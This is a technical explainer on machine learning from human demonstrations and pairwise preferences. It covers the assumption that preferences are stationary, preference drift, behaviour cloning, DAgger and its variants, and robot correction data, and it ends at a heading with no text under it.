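# Learning from human demonstrations and pairwise preferences, and the assumption that the preferences stay fixed

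## What people can teach a machine, and what it means for their preferences to be stationary

Learning from human demonstrations and preferences is a form of machine learning in which people teach a system by performing a task or by judging what the system does. Engineers use it when a task is easy to do, or easy to recognise as well done, but hard to specify in code. Robot arms, self-driving cars and chatbots have learned partly this way. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sorts the methods into two groups by the signal the expert gives. In one group, the expert rewards good actions and penalises bad ones. In the other, the expert performs the task and the learner tries to match the expert's behaviour.

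Both groups need an assumption about the teacher, usually that what the teacher wants stays the same during the teaching and later, when people use the finished system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing methods for making AI systems act on people's preferences unrealistically represent those preferences as a single function that never changes. The assumption can fail for several unrelated reasons, and how much harm results depends on how it fails.

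### Showing, correcting and comparing

A writing assistant that drafts replies to a person's email has a *policy*, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. The situation is the incoming message plus the draft so far, and the action is the next piece of text. A *reward function* gives higher scores to behaviour the person prefers. For example, a polite two-line reply might score 3 and a curt one −1. The person never writes these scores down, so the system has to infer them from what she does or do without them.

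She can teach the assistant by giving it twenty replies she wrote herself. Each is a *demonstration*, a record of a person performing the task that pairs situations with the actions taken in them. She can also repair a draft the assistant wrote, which is a *correction*. Or the assistant can show her two drafts and ask which is better, and her answer is a *pairwise comparison*. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes a demonstration as a standalone example of ideal behaviour and a correction as an improvement on a particular imperfect attempt. A correction therefore contains a comparison, since the repaired draft should be better than the original.

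*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats all of these signals as choices a user makes, with some random error, under one reward function. She is more likely to pick an option with a higher reward. The signals differ in the options available. In a comparison she picks from two drafts, in a demonstration from every reply she could have written, and in a correction from every change she could have made. The reward function doesn't depend on time, so a reply that scores 3 in January also scores 3 in June.

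### The definition

Preferences are *stationary* if the probability of each answer to a given question does not depend on when the person answers it. Write $p_t(A \succ B \mid x)$ for the probability that the user, at date $t$, prefers draft $A$ to draft $B$ as a reply to message $x$. Her preferences are stationary if

$$p_s(A \succ B \mid x) = p_t(A \succ B \mid x)$$

for every message, every pair of drafts and every two dates $s$ and $t$. For demonstrations the same condition applies to the probability of each action in each situation.

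By this definition, a person with stationary preferences can still make inconsistent choices. A user who picks the longer of two drafts with probability 0.8 every week has stationary preferences, but if she is asked the same question twice, her answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking things by forced choices, describes the usual convention, which goes back to Block and Marschak. Under this convention, a person prefers *a* to *b* if she chooses *a* at least half the time.

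Contradictory answers are therefore weak evidence of change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session. On average, participants gave an answer other than their usual one 6–20% of the time, depending on the question, and did so more often when each patient had some advantage over the other. Someone with fixed probabilities would produce roughly these figures if she gave her usual answer with probability between 0.80 and 0.94. A second finding is harder to explain by fixed probabilities. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random error alone would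 lower agreement by the same amount regardless of the time between sessions.

A "given question" includes its circumstances. Suppose the user likes long replies to clients and short ones to colleagues. Those are two questions, each with a stable answer. If more of her email starts coming from colleagues, she will pick a smaller share of long drafts even though her preferences haven't changed. The same can happen on a large scale. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the English share of the site's prompts fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. A shift in the votes over those months could come from the change in questions alone.

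Many methods also need the answers to be independent, meaning that earlier answers have no bearing on later ones. An experiment with snacks shows why it helps to distinguish independence from stationarity. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, participants chose between pairs of snacks, and some pairs appeared twice in a session. If the probabilities were fixed and the choices independent, the number of choices in between would not affect the chance of picking the same snack both times. But people repeated their choice more often when the two presentations were close together. The paper concludes that preferences are not fixed even within a single session. The result rules out fixed probabilities combined with independent choices, but it does not settle whether people's tastes shifted to a new level or fluctuated around a constant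 one. If they only fluctuated, the long-run probabilities would not change.

The word "stationary" is also applied to policies, which causes confusion. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define a policy as a sequence of functions, one for each time step of a task. A *stationary policy* uses the same function at every step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, likewise describe a non-stationary policy as one policy for each time step. These steps occur within a single performance of the task, such as writing an email, whereas preferences hold or change over days and months. A writer who follows one rule for line one and another for line five has a non-stationary policy, but her preferences are stationary if she keeps to those rules all year. An assistant can also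 have a stationary policy while the user who trains it changes her mind every week.

### How preferences fail to be stationary

The assumption of fixed preferences fails most plainly under *preference drift*, a change in the probabilities from causes outside the learning system. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists new information, social influence and cultural trends among the causes, and notes that a method that doesn't account for drift will treat it as noise and give old answers as much weight as new ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds generational change and abrupt shifts in circumstances, and warns that a system tied closely to a user's past preferences will fit her less and less well. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) models a more mundane case, a household user whose hidden preferences may change at any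 moment, for instance when her favourite drink changes.

A change in who responds can look like a change in people's preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, observes that one user may welcome a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Suppose one type of user picks the longer draft with probability 0.8 and another type with probability 0.2, and neither ever changes. If the first type makes up three quarters of the respondents, the longer draft wins 65% of the time. If that type later makes up one quarter, the longer draft wins 35% of the time, and the pooled preference reverses.

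*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or reject both as bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. A changing pool of voters cannot fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within the same voter, by 1.90 points a month among 24,508 identifiers that the researchers could follow for at least a month. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one may cover several people. Newcomers were also harsher, from their first recorded vote. The most likely cause is that better models had raised people's expectations of all models, so the preferences used to judge any one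 unchanged model drifted.

Among the same votes, the stronger model's share of those that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes came in. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who relies on comparisons. To explain the contrast, Chen and colleagues suppose that a voter rejects both answers when neither reaches her threshold. She doesn't need a threshold to pick the better answer, so it can rise without changing the ranking. Stationarity therefore belongs to a particular question, not to a person as a whole. Answers to "Is either of these acceptable?" drifted while answers to "Which is better?" held steady, at least in the aggregate, where individual changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

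People may still be learning while they teach a machine. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give three examples: a person demonstrating a task to a robot gets better at it during the session, a listener finds out how much she enjoys a genre of music only by trying it, and someone labelling images comes to understand the instructions after a few dozen pictures. The robot's teacher becomes more skilled but wants the same outcome throughout. The labeller would later consider her early answers mistakes, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* accordingly treats labels that change over time as data errors, with calibration tasks and periodic audits as the remedy. The music listener is harder to handle. If she has settled tastes that she is only now discovering, a system can aim at what she would want once she knew more. But *Beyond Preferences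 in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this aim gives no guidance when a person's informed preferences themselves change.

Other answers never expressed a settled preference. People who hold no view on a question will usually answer it anyway, or form a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of chatbot ratings for cases in which one person had rated the same exchange more than once. One annotator had scored a "Hello" and the chatbot's stock greeting at 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, the researchers judged that 57% had no preference behind them and 32% were preferences constructed on the spot. They had selected those cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages do not measure how common the problem is.

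The definition of stationary preferences doesn't suit answers like these well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which researchers can measure and may defensibly train on. If that 75% holds from month to month, her preferences are stationary. But the definition also covers a person who always answers at random, whose answers teach the machine nothing. When answers depend on the wording or the order of the options, redesigning the questionnaire can change the probabilities even if nobody's values have changed.

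Finally, the trained system can itself alter what people want, an *induced preference change*, as when an assistant's habits become the user's own.

### What each family of methods holds fixed

Three families of methods turn these signals into behaviour, and each of them needs something different to stay put.

| Method family | What the person supplies | What the learner estimates | What must stay fixed |
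|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning with corrective data | Demonstrations, then the right action in situations the learner has reached | A policy that predicts the expert's action | The expert's action rule |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning | Comparisons of two responses or stretches of behaviour | Usually a reward function, then a policy that scores well on it | The reward function |
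| Dueling bandits | The winner of each pair of options that the learner picks | Which option is best, from how often each beats the others | The table of win probabilities |

Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to predict what the demonstrator would do. Foster and colleagues define its data as the recorded behaviour of one expert policy, and DAgger, the best-known way of adding corrections, queries that same expert policy in every round. Preference-based reinforcement learning usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their scores, and in the standard version these scores do not change over time. For dueling bandits, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) explicitly assumes that the probabilities $q_{i,j}$ of option $i$ beating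 option $j$ are "stationary and independent", whatever happened in earlier rounds.

A person can meet some of these requirements and not others. A demonstrator who grows more skilful changes her action rule but not her reward function, so she breaks the first requirement but still meets the second. If the reward function and the amount of random error are fixed, the win probabilities are fixed too. But fixed win probabilities do not imply a fixed reward function, because they may contain cycles, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of scores can reproduce those.

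### A running example

Suppose the user of the writing assistant makes 100 comparisons, one after another. Each time, she sees a longer and a shorter draft of a reply and says which she prefers. She could realistically care about length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 French-language votes on chatbot answers, reports that earlier studies had linked preferences to length and verbosity. Its own estimates for length, formatting and language overlap considerably, so a preference for length is hard to isolate in real votes. The drafts in this example differ only in length to avoid that problem.

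In the first 60 comparisons she prefers the longer draft with probability 0.8, and in the last 40 with probability 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, her choices match the expected counts exactly, so she picks the longer draft 48 times in the first 60 and 8 times in the last 40. One in five of her answers goes against her current taste throughout, and only the direction of that taste changes. The assistant has the 100 answers in order, but it doesn't have the two probabilities or know when her taste changed, and the answers don't show why it did.

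## Training a policy on demonstrations and corrections

The user can compare drafts only once the assistant can write them, and the simplest way to teach it is behaviour cloning on replies she has already sent. The method needs no reward function and no trial and error, and engineers have used it since the 1980s. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early success, Carnegie Mellon University's ALVINN project. A neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to steer a vehicle from camera images, and the vehicle drove itself across North America.

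### Behaviour cloning step by step

The engineer starts with a set $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations and splits each one into pairs $(s, a)$ of a situation and the action taken in it. An 80-word email yields about 80 pairs, one for each word.

The engineer then chooses a family of candidate policies $\pi_\theta$, for instance a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$, and searches for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. In the notation used here, the loss that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives for policies that output probabilities is

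$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

This is the *log loss*. A word the user wrote adds 0.11 to the loss if the assistant gave it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, engineers often minimise the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions instead.

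After training, the policy runs without the demonstrator. The assistant picks a word, and the draft with that word added becomes its next situation, so its choices determine what it has to deal with later. In ordinary supervised learning, predictions don't affect later inputs. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph.

### Why small errors compound

Suppose the user always opens her replies with a short greeting, and one day the assistant opens a draft with a long apology. The training data contain little information about which word should follow such an opening. The assistant's next choice is therefore likely to be poor too, and the draft moves further away from anything she has written. The same problem arises when a self-driving car drifts towards the kerb after being trained on a human driver who always kept to the middle of the lane.

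Ross and colleagues quote a bound on the damage from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let a task last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$. If the learner departs from the expert's action with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the situations that the *expert* reaches, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

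The bound grows with the square of $T$ because it multiplies the chance of a mistake by the damage that can follow. Until its first mistake, the learner faces the same situations the expert would, so the chance of a mistake during the run is at most $T\epsilon$. After that, nothing in the training data limits the damage, which can reach $T$. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.1 and the damage at most 100, so the expected damage is at most 10. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, the learner would average only 0.1 mistakes per run.

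Some tasks are this bad. In a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen, each prediction takes the previous one as an input, and the formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same $T$ and $\epsilon$. But $T^2\epsilon$ is a worst case. On a wide, empty road, a small steering error does almost no harm, so a low $\epsilon$ may be enough.

### The DAgger loop

More demonstrations of the same kind don't fill the gap, because a good expert keeps avoiding the situations in which the learner needs help. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, lets the learner act and asks the expert what she would have done. The loop runs for $N$ rounds:

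1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any initial policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, form the acting policy $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step the expert's action takes effect with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the learner's does.
3. Run $\pi_i$ and record the situations it reaches.
4. Ask the expert for her action in every one of those situations, including those where the learner was acting. The result is $\mathcal{D}_i = \{(s, \pi^*(s))\}$.
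5. Add $\mathcal{D}_i$ to $\mathcal{D}$.
6. Train $\hat\pi_{i+1}$ on the whole of $\mathcal{D}$ by supervised learning.
7. After the last round, keep whichever policy did best on validation data.

The learner's behaviour determines which situations enter the dataset, but its actions never become training targets. For example, when the assistant opens with a long apology, the user writes how she would continue from there. The retrained assistant then has an example of how to recover from such an opening.

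Ross and colleagues typically set $\beta_1 = 1$, which makes the first round plain behaviour cloning. The expert's weight can then shrink gradually, for instance as $0.5^{\,i-1}$, or drop to zero at once. Early policies make so many mistakes that they reach situations a better policy would never see, so some expert control in the early rounds avoids labelling a lot of useless data. The theory requires only that the average of the weights tend to zero as the number of rounds grows.

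### No-regret learning and the cost of one mistake

Online learning is the study of repeated decisions in which a learner commits to a policy, finds out the loss for that round, and then chooses again. One strategy, Follow-the-Leader, always picks the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. DAgger does this when it retrains on the whole dataset. Ross and colleagues therefore treat each round of DAgger as a round of online learning, with the loss

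$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big],$$

where $d_{\pi_i}$ is the distribution of situations reached in round $i$ and $\ell(s,\pi)$ measures how far $\pi$ disagrees with the expert in situation $s$. An algorithm has *no regret* if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;-\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) \;\le\; \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0.$$

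The quantity on the left is the average *static regret*, a measure that returns in a different form for learning from comparisons.

If that best single policy has loss $\epsilon_N$, the learner's policies have an average loss of at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$, and the best of them does at least as well as the average. So once the expert's share of control is negligible, at least one policy in the sequence rarely disagrees with the expert in the situations that policy itself reaches. Behaviour cloning doesn't guarantee this, because its error rate is measured in the situations the expert reaches.

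What a disagreement costs depends on how easily the expert could repair it. Let $u$ be the largest increase in total cost from taking one wrong action and then handing over to the expert for all the remaining steps. Now compare a run in which the learner acts for $t$ steps before the expert takes over with one in which the learner acts for $t+1$. The expected costs differ only through the chance that the learner picks a different action at that one step, and such a choice adds at most $u$. Lengthening the learner's share one step at a time turns the expert's run into the learner's in $T$ moves, so

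$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ now refers to the learner's own situations. DAgger's full guarantee has one more term, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, as before, the main term is 0.1 if a mistake sets the policy back only one step ($u = 1$), and 0.5 if the expert needs the equivalent of five steps to recover, compared with 10 for cloning. Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as dropping a glass or sending an email to the wrong person. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 10 again.

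This comparison makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is, because $\epsilon$ differs between the two bounds. The situations the learner reaches are more varied than the expert's and may be harder to fit. An error rate of 0.01 in those situations, with $u = 5$, would give a bound of 5. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss or another no-regret learner, and deep networks generally don't satisfy the convexity condition. For small samples, the general guarantee requires on the order of $u^2T^2\log(1/\delta)$ rounds, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. For a 100-step task, that could mean tens of thousands of rounds, although Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis to require far fewer, and they used 20 rounds in their experiments.

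### The original experiments

Those experiments, which the group presented at a conference in 2011, are still the clearest illustration of the mechanism. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller had to steer a kart around a track floating in space, using only a shrunken image of the screen. A human player supplied the correct joystick position for each image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

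Plain behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of training data, because the expert's laps were all much alike and additional ones showed almost nothing about how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and never did after 15. SMILe, an older iterative method that mixes many policies at random, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

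In Super Mario Bros., the expert was instead a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. With DAgger's best version, which halved the expert's weight every round, Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units before he died, ran out of time or finished the stage. Dropping the weight to zero after the first round gave an average of 2,980. Cloning stagnated far below both figures because the planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no example of what to do when Mario was already pressed against one, and he got stuck there.

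The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program read a word letter by letter and used its previous prediction to help identify the next letter. Cloning reached 83.6% accuracy and DAgger 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on earlier predictions, so a wrong prediction had less effect on later ones.

### Labelling afterwards or taking the controls

Step 4 of the loop is harder for a person than for a planning program. To label a drive, the labeller has to say how she would turn the wheel at each moment while the car does something else. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people need to feel the effect of their actions to perform well. If $\beta_i = 0$, the labeller gets no such feedback, since her actions never reach the car. If $\beta_i$ is between 0 and 1, control switches at random between her and the policy, which she experiences as a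 lag in the steering. She may overcorrect, or gradually change the way she drives.

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets the person decide who is in control. The learner drives until the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation. She then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control when she chooses. She has uninterrupted control during these recoveries, and only her actions during them are added to the dataset.

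Kelly and colleagues tested the idea on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled actions. The two interactive methods, DAgger and HG-DAgger, then collected up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds, while cloning received the same amount of additional expert data. In the road test, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger left the road once and had one collision, while HG-DAgger had no incidents. The distribution of HG-DAgger's steering angles was also 21% closer to the human driver's than DAgger's was. The researchers acknowledge that with so few incidents the ranking is only suggestive. Their simulations support the same ranking. In those simulations, DAgger also became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had more of the control, and the researchers suspect that this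 was because the human labels had become worse.

A supervisor who takes over must watch continuously and react quickly, and the dataset omits every situation she thought safe enough to leave alone. The $uT\epsilon$ bound therefore does not carry over directly, because it needs the error rate across everything the learner reaches. The data also depends on her rule for when to intervene, so it changes if she grows stricter or more trusting, even if she drives exactly as before. For the writing assistant, labelling afterwards is the natural choice because a draft stays as it is while the user thinks about it, so there is no lag to disturb her.

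### Corrective data in robots today

Many current robots use *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually adapt them to a task by cloning successful demonstrations, which still has the old weakness. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness on a pair of robot arms. For each task they collected 200 expert demonstrations and 50 recovery episodes, in which an operator steered the robot by remote control from a failure back to success. In the hardest tests, a person disturbed the robot once per trial, for example by moving an object or forcing it to slip.

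On two tasks, pouring water and folding a towel, the model trained only on successes completed 20% of disturbed trials. RePO-VLA, the full method, completed 30% with the original amount of recovery data, 65% with twice as much, and 75% with four times as much. With the original amount, a simpler version that cloned the successes and the recoveries did better than the full method, completing 40%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

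How the engineers organised the data mattered at least as much as how much of it they had. The towel task shows this best:

| Training data for folding a towel | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| Whole recovery episodes added, including the mistakes | 0% | not tested |
| Only the corrective part of each episode added | 40% | 20% |
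| Four times the recovery data, no quality labels | 20% | 20% |
| The same data with quality labels (RePO-VLA) | 70% | 70% |

The quality labels are numbers between 0 and 1 that the policy receives as an additional input. Actions leading into a failure get 0, while successful and corrective actions get 1. Engineers keep the input at 1 when the robot is working. Without such labels, the policy copies errors as well as corrections. Liufu and colleagues call the version in the second row "DAgger-style", but its failure is little evidence against DAgger itself, which replaces the learner's mistaken actions with the expert's so that the policy never imitates the mistakes.

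Human correction is expensive, and two papers from November 2026 try to reduce the need for it. *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human with a coding agent that examines failed attempts, traces each failure back to where it began, and writes small programs that complete the task from there. Fine-tuning on the results raised a robot model's success rate from 79.4% to 87.8% on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks. Fine-tuning the model only on its own successes raised it to 81.4%, so most of the gain came from the corrections. On three kitchen tasks, the success rate rose from 0% to 30%.

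In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) leave the robot's policy unchanged. The person explains each correction in words, and the method turns the explanation into a penalty that applies only in the relevant circumstances, such as a penalty for tilting the mug while putting it down. The robot then chooses the candidate movement with the lowest penalty. Five to eight corrections per task brought average progress on real tasks to 61.0%, against 35.1% for the next-best method. The corrections also carried over to new objects and scenes, which is hard to achieve when the robot only learns which action goes with which image.

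### When cloning is enough

In 2024, Foster and colleagues analyzed how many demonstrations cloning needs and found that, with log loss, the number need not depend on the length of the task. The $T^2\epsilon$ bound instead takes the error rate per step as given. The theory therefore makes a weaker case that cloning is a poor method and correction is necessary than the bound alone might suggest.

Let $\rho$ be the probability that learner and expert choose differently at *some* step of a run. If the total reward for a run always lies between 0 and $R$, the learner falls short of the expert by at most $R\rho$. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, $\rho$ is the same number whether one follows the expert's run or the learner's, since the two coincide up to the first disagreement. The shift from the expert's situations to the learner's therefore costs nothing in this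 calculation. Minimising log loss amounts to fitting the probability of whole runs, and this pushes $\rho$ down in proportion to the number of demonstrations $n$, however long each of them is. The resulting guarantee, which holds with probability $1-\delta$, is

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the learner's family. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 0.085 when $R = 1$, as in a task that simply succeeds or fails. This is true for 10 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$, which is what DAgger achieves when $u$ is small.

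The older bound remains correct. A fixed error rate per step can make total error grow with the square of the run's length, but a longer run also contains more recorded actions to learn from, and training with log loss makes use of them. Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive method can improve on their result in every case, even when mistakes are easy to repair.

The result depends on conditions that people often violate. The learner's family of policies must contain the expert's exact policy, and the policy must share its parameters across steps, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns when every step earns reward. The expert must also be deterministic. If she chooses at random among several acceptable actions, the shortfall shrinks only with $1/\sqrt{n}$ in general, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows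 with $T^2$ when every step earns reward, with or without interaction. In the experiments, which included a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably hurt the imitator. But the experts were neural networks, and each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so the first condition held by design, which no one can arrange for a human demonstrator.

Foster and colleagues therefore expect corrections to help in particular cases. If even the best policy in the family makes some errors, these can again be multiplied by the length of the task. Interaction can also take the learner to an informative situation that the expert would never enter. Sometimes the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but recovering from a wrong first move is easy. In an artificial two-step example, DAgger does not learn to imitate the first move but learns to recover, and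 it succeeds after a few episodes, while methods limited to recorded demonstrations can need arbitrarily many.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turned this last idea into a general result. Their algorithm, OVI, needs a model that can represent the expert's *value function* (the total reward to expect after an action if the expert carries on from there), but not the expert's policy. The value function can be much simpler than the policy. If ten greetings work equally well, a value function gives them all the same score, whereas a cloned policy has to reproduce how often the expert uses each. They proved that learning under this weaker requirement takes interaction, because without it the amount of data must grow with the complexity of the expert's policies or the number of situations. In their simulations, OVI beat both cloning and DAgger, by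 the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. This is common in practice, for example when a company trains a small language model to copy a large one.

Exact agreement is a sensible target for words but not for a robot's continuous actions, where $\rho$ is useless as a measure because a steering angle that is off by a hundredth of a degree counts as a disagreement. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is also smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances. If the error grew by 5% per step, 100 steps would multiply it by about 130. The proof constructs two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations, such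 that imitating the expert well makes at least one of them unstable. These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in their experiments with a walking figure.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two alternatives to repeated correction. When the system is stable on its own, the policy can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, which gives errors less opportunity to affect its later decisions. When the system is not stable, engineers can add random noise to the expert's movements while she demonstrates, so that the recordings show her recovering from small disturbances. In one simulated task, noise did as well as more elaborate iterative methods, and in another it was more reliable than DAgger. Adding noise also lets engineers collect all the data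 at once, which shortens the time over which the expert has to stay the same.

How much corrections help therefore depends largely on what the demonstrations already contain. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) tested DAgger with several computer experts on a planning problem and found meaningful gains mainly with the one that had complete information about the future. The other experts made their decisions without that information, so their demonstrations already covered much of what the learner would meet, and further rounds added little. For one of them, interaction more than doubled the training time. Plain cloning suits the writing assistant fairly well because the assistant chooses among discrete words and shares its parameters across steps. The weak point is that the user doesn't always answer the same email in the same way.

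### One expert for every round

In the DAgger loop, the learner's policy $\hat\pi_i$ has an index because it changes each round, while the expert's policy $\pi^*$ stays fixed. The same $\pi^*$ acts in step 2, labels every situation in step 4, and defines both the disagreement $\ell(s,\pi)$ and the repair cost $u$. Osa and colleagues note that many imitation methods implicitly assume a single expert.

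A person's answers can vary randomly even when her preferences stay fixed. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that even expert demonstrators rely on memory as well as the current situation, so they may act differently when the same situation recurs. A policy that outputs probabilities can represent this variation as long as the probabilities don't change.

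The no-regret argument allows the loss to change arbitrarily between rounds, but its benchmark is the best *single* policy over all rounds. If the expert's rule changes halfway (the subject of the next section), no single policy fits both halves, so $\epsilon_N$ stays high and the guarantee, though still true, is of little use. The loop also never discards data. If the user starts to prefer shorter replies after round 8, her labels from rounds 1 to 8 keep their full weight in every later retraining.

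## Demonstrators who change while they teach

DAgger keeps every label at full weight, so if the expert changes her rule, the learner will imitate a blend of the old rule and the new one. The loss function determines the blend. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road and a car can pass it on either side. Steering runs from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right). The expert labels this situation 20 times, steering left (−1) in the first 12 labels and right (+1) in the last 8.

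### The average of two rules

With squared loss, the best single action $a$ minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{20}\big[12\,(a+1)^2 + 8\,(a-1)^2\big],$$

and the minimum is at the mean of the labels, −0.2. The loss there is 0.96, against 1.6 for steering left and 2.4 for steering right. The trained car goes almost straight ahead and may hit the obstacle, which the expert never wanted at any point. More labels fix this only slowly. If she steers right from now on, the policy needs 4 more labels to reach 0 and 100 more to reach +0.8.

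The same failure occurs on real robots when both options are acceptable. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block past an obstacle, and half of the 100 demonstrations went left while the other half went right. The policy cloned with squared loss pushed the block forward into the obstacle.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, trace such conflicting labels to differences in style between experts, equally good choices, or factors the policy doesn't observe. In the steering example, the unobserved factor is the date. They also found few such conflicts in standard simulated robot benchmarks, where policies that output a single action remain competitive. A good score on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method can cope with a changing teacher.

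### Policies that can represent several actions

The averaging happens because the policy must give one answer per situation. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) removes that restriction by modelling the action as a mixture of bell curves, each of which can be centred on a different action. An even simpler remedy is to treat "left" and "right" as separate options and train with log loss. The best policy then gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4, the same shares as in the labels. The car passes the obstacle every time, provided it sticks to the side it has picked.

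The car still passes on the left 60% of the time, although the expert now steers right. If the engineer makes it always take the most probable action, it always goes left. Shuffling the order of the 20 labels would change neither the squared loss nor the log loss, so training doesn't distinguish current labels from old ones. The writing assistant can't average two greetings, but if the user wrote "Dear" in 12 replies and "Hi" in the 8 most recent, it too will keep preferring the old choice, "Dear".

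Some policies that can represent several actions lose all but one in training. *Diffusion policies*, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a movement, are popular partly because different noise should lead to different valid movements. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* on a task in which a robot must turn a T-shaped object by 180 degrees, clockwise or counterclockwise. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so that each training batch contained both directions equally. They then trained ten policies that differed only in the random seed. On average, each policy turned the object in its more frequent direction in 97.6% of attempts, and that direction varied with the seed. If a teacher changes her mind between demonstrations, the random seed could therefore determine which of her two rules the robot follows.

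The researchers matched similar movements with similar noise during training, which restored both directions. That result is right only if both directions are still acceptable. If one is out of date, the engineer can give the policy the date as an input or give old labels less weight. Either way, the engineer has to assume that the expert's latest rule will still hold when people use the system.

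### A teacher who settles down

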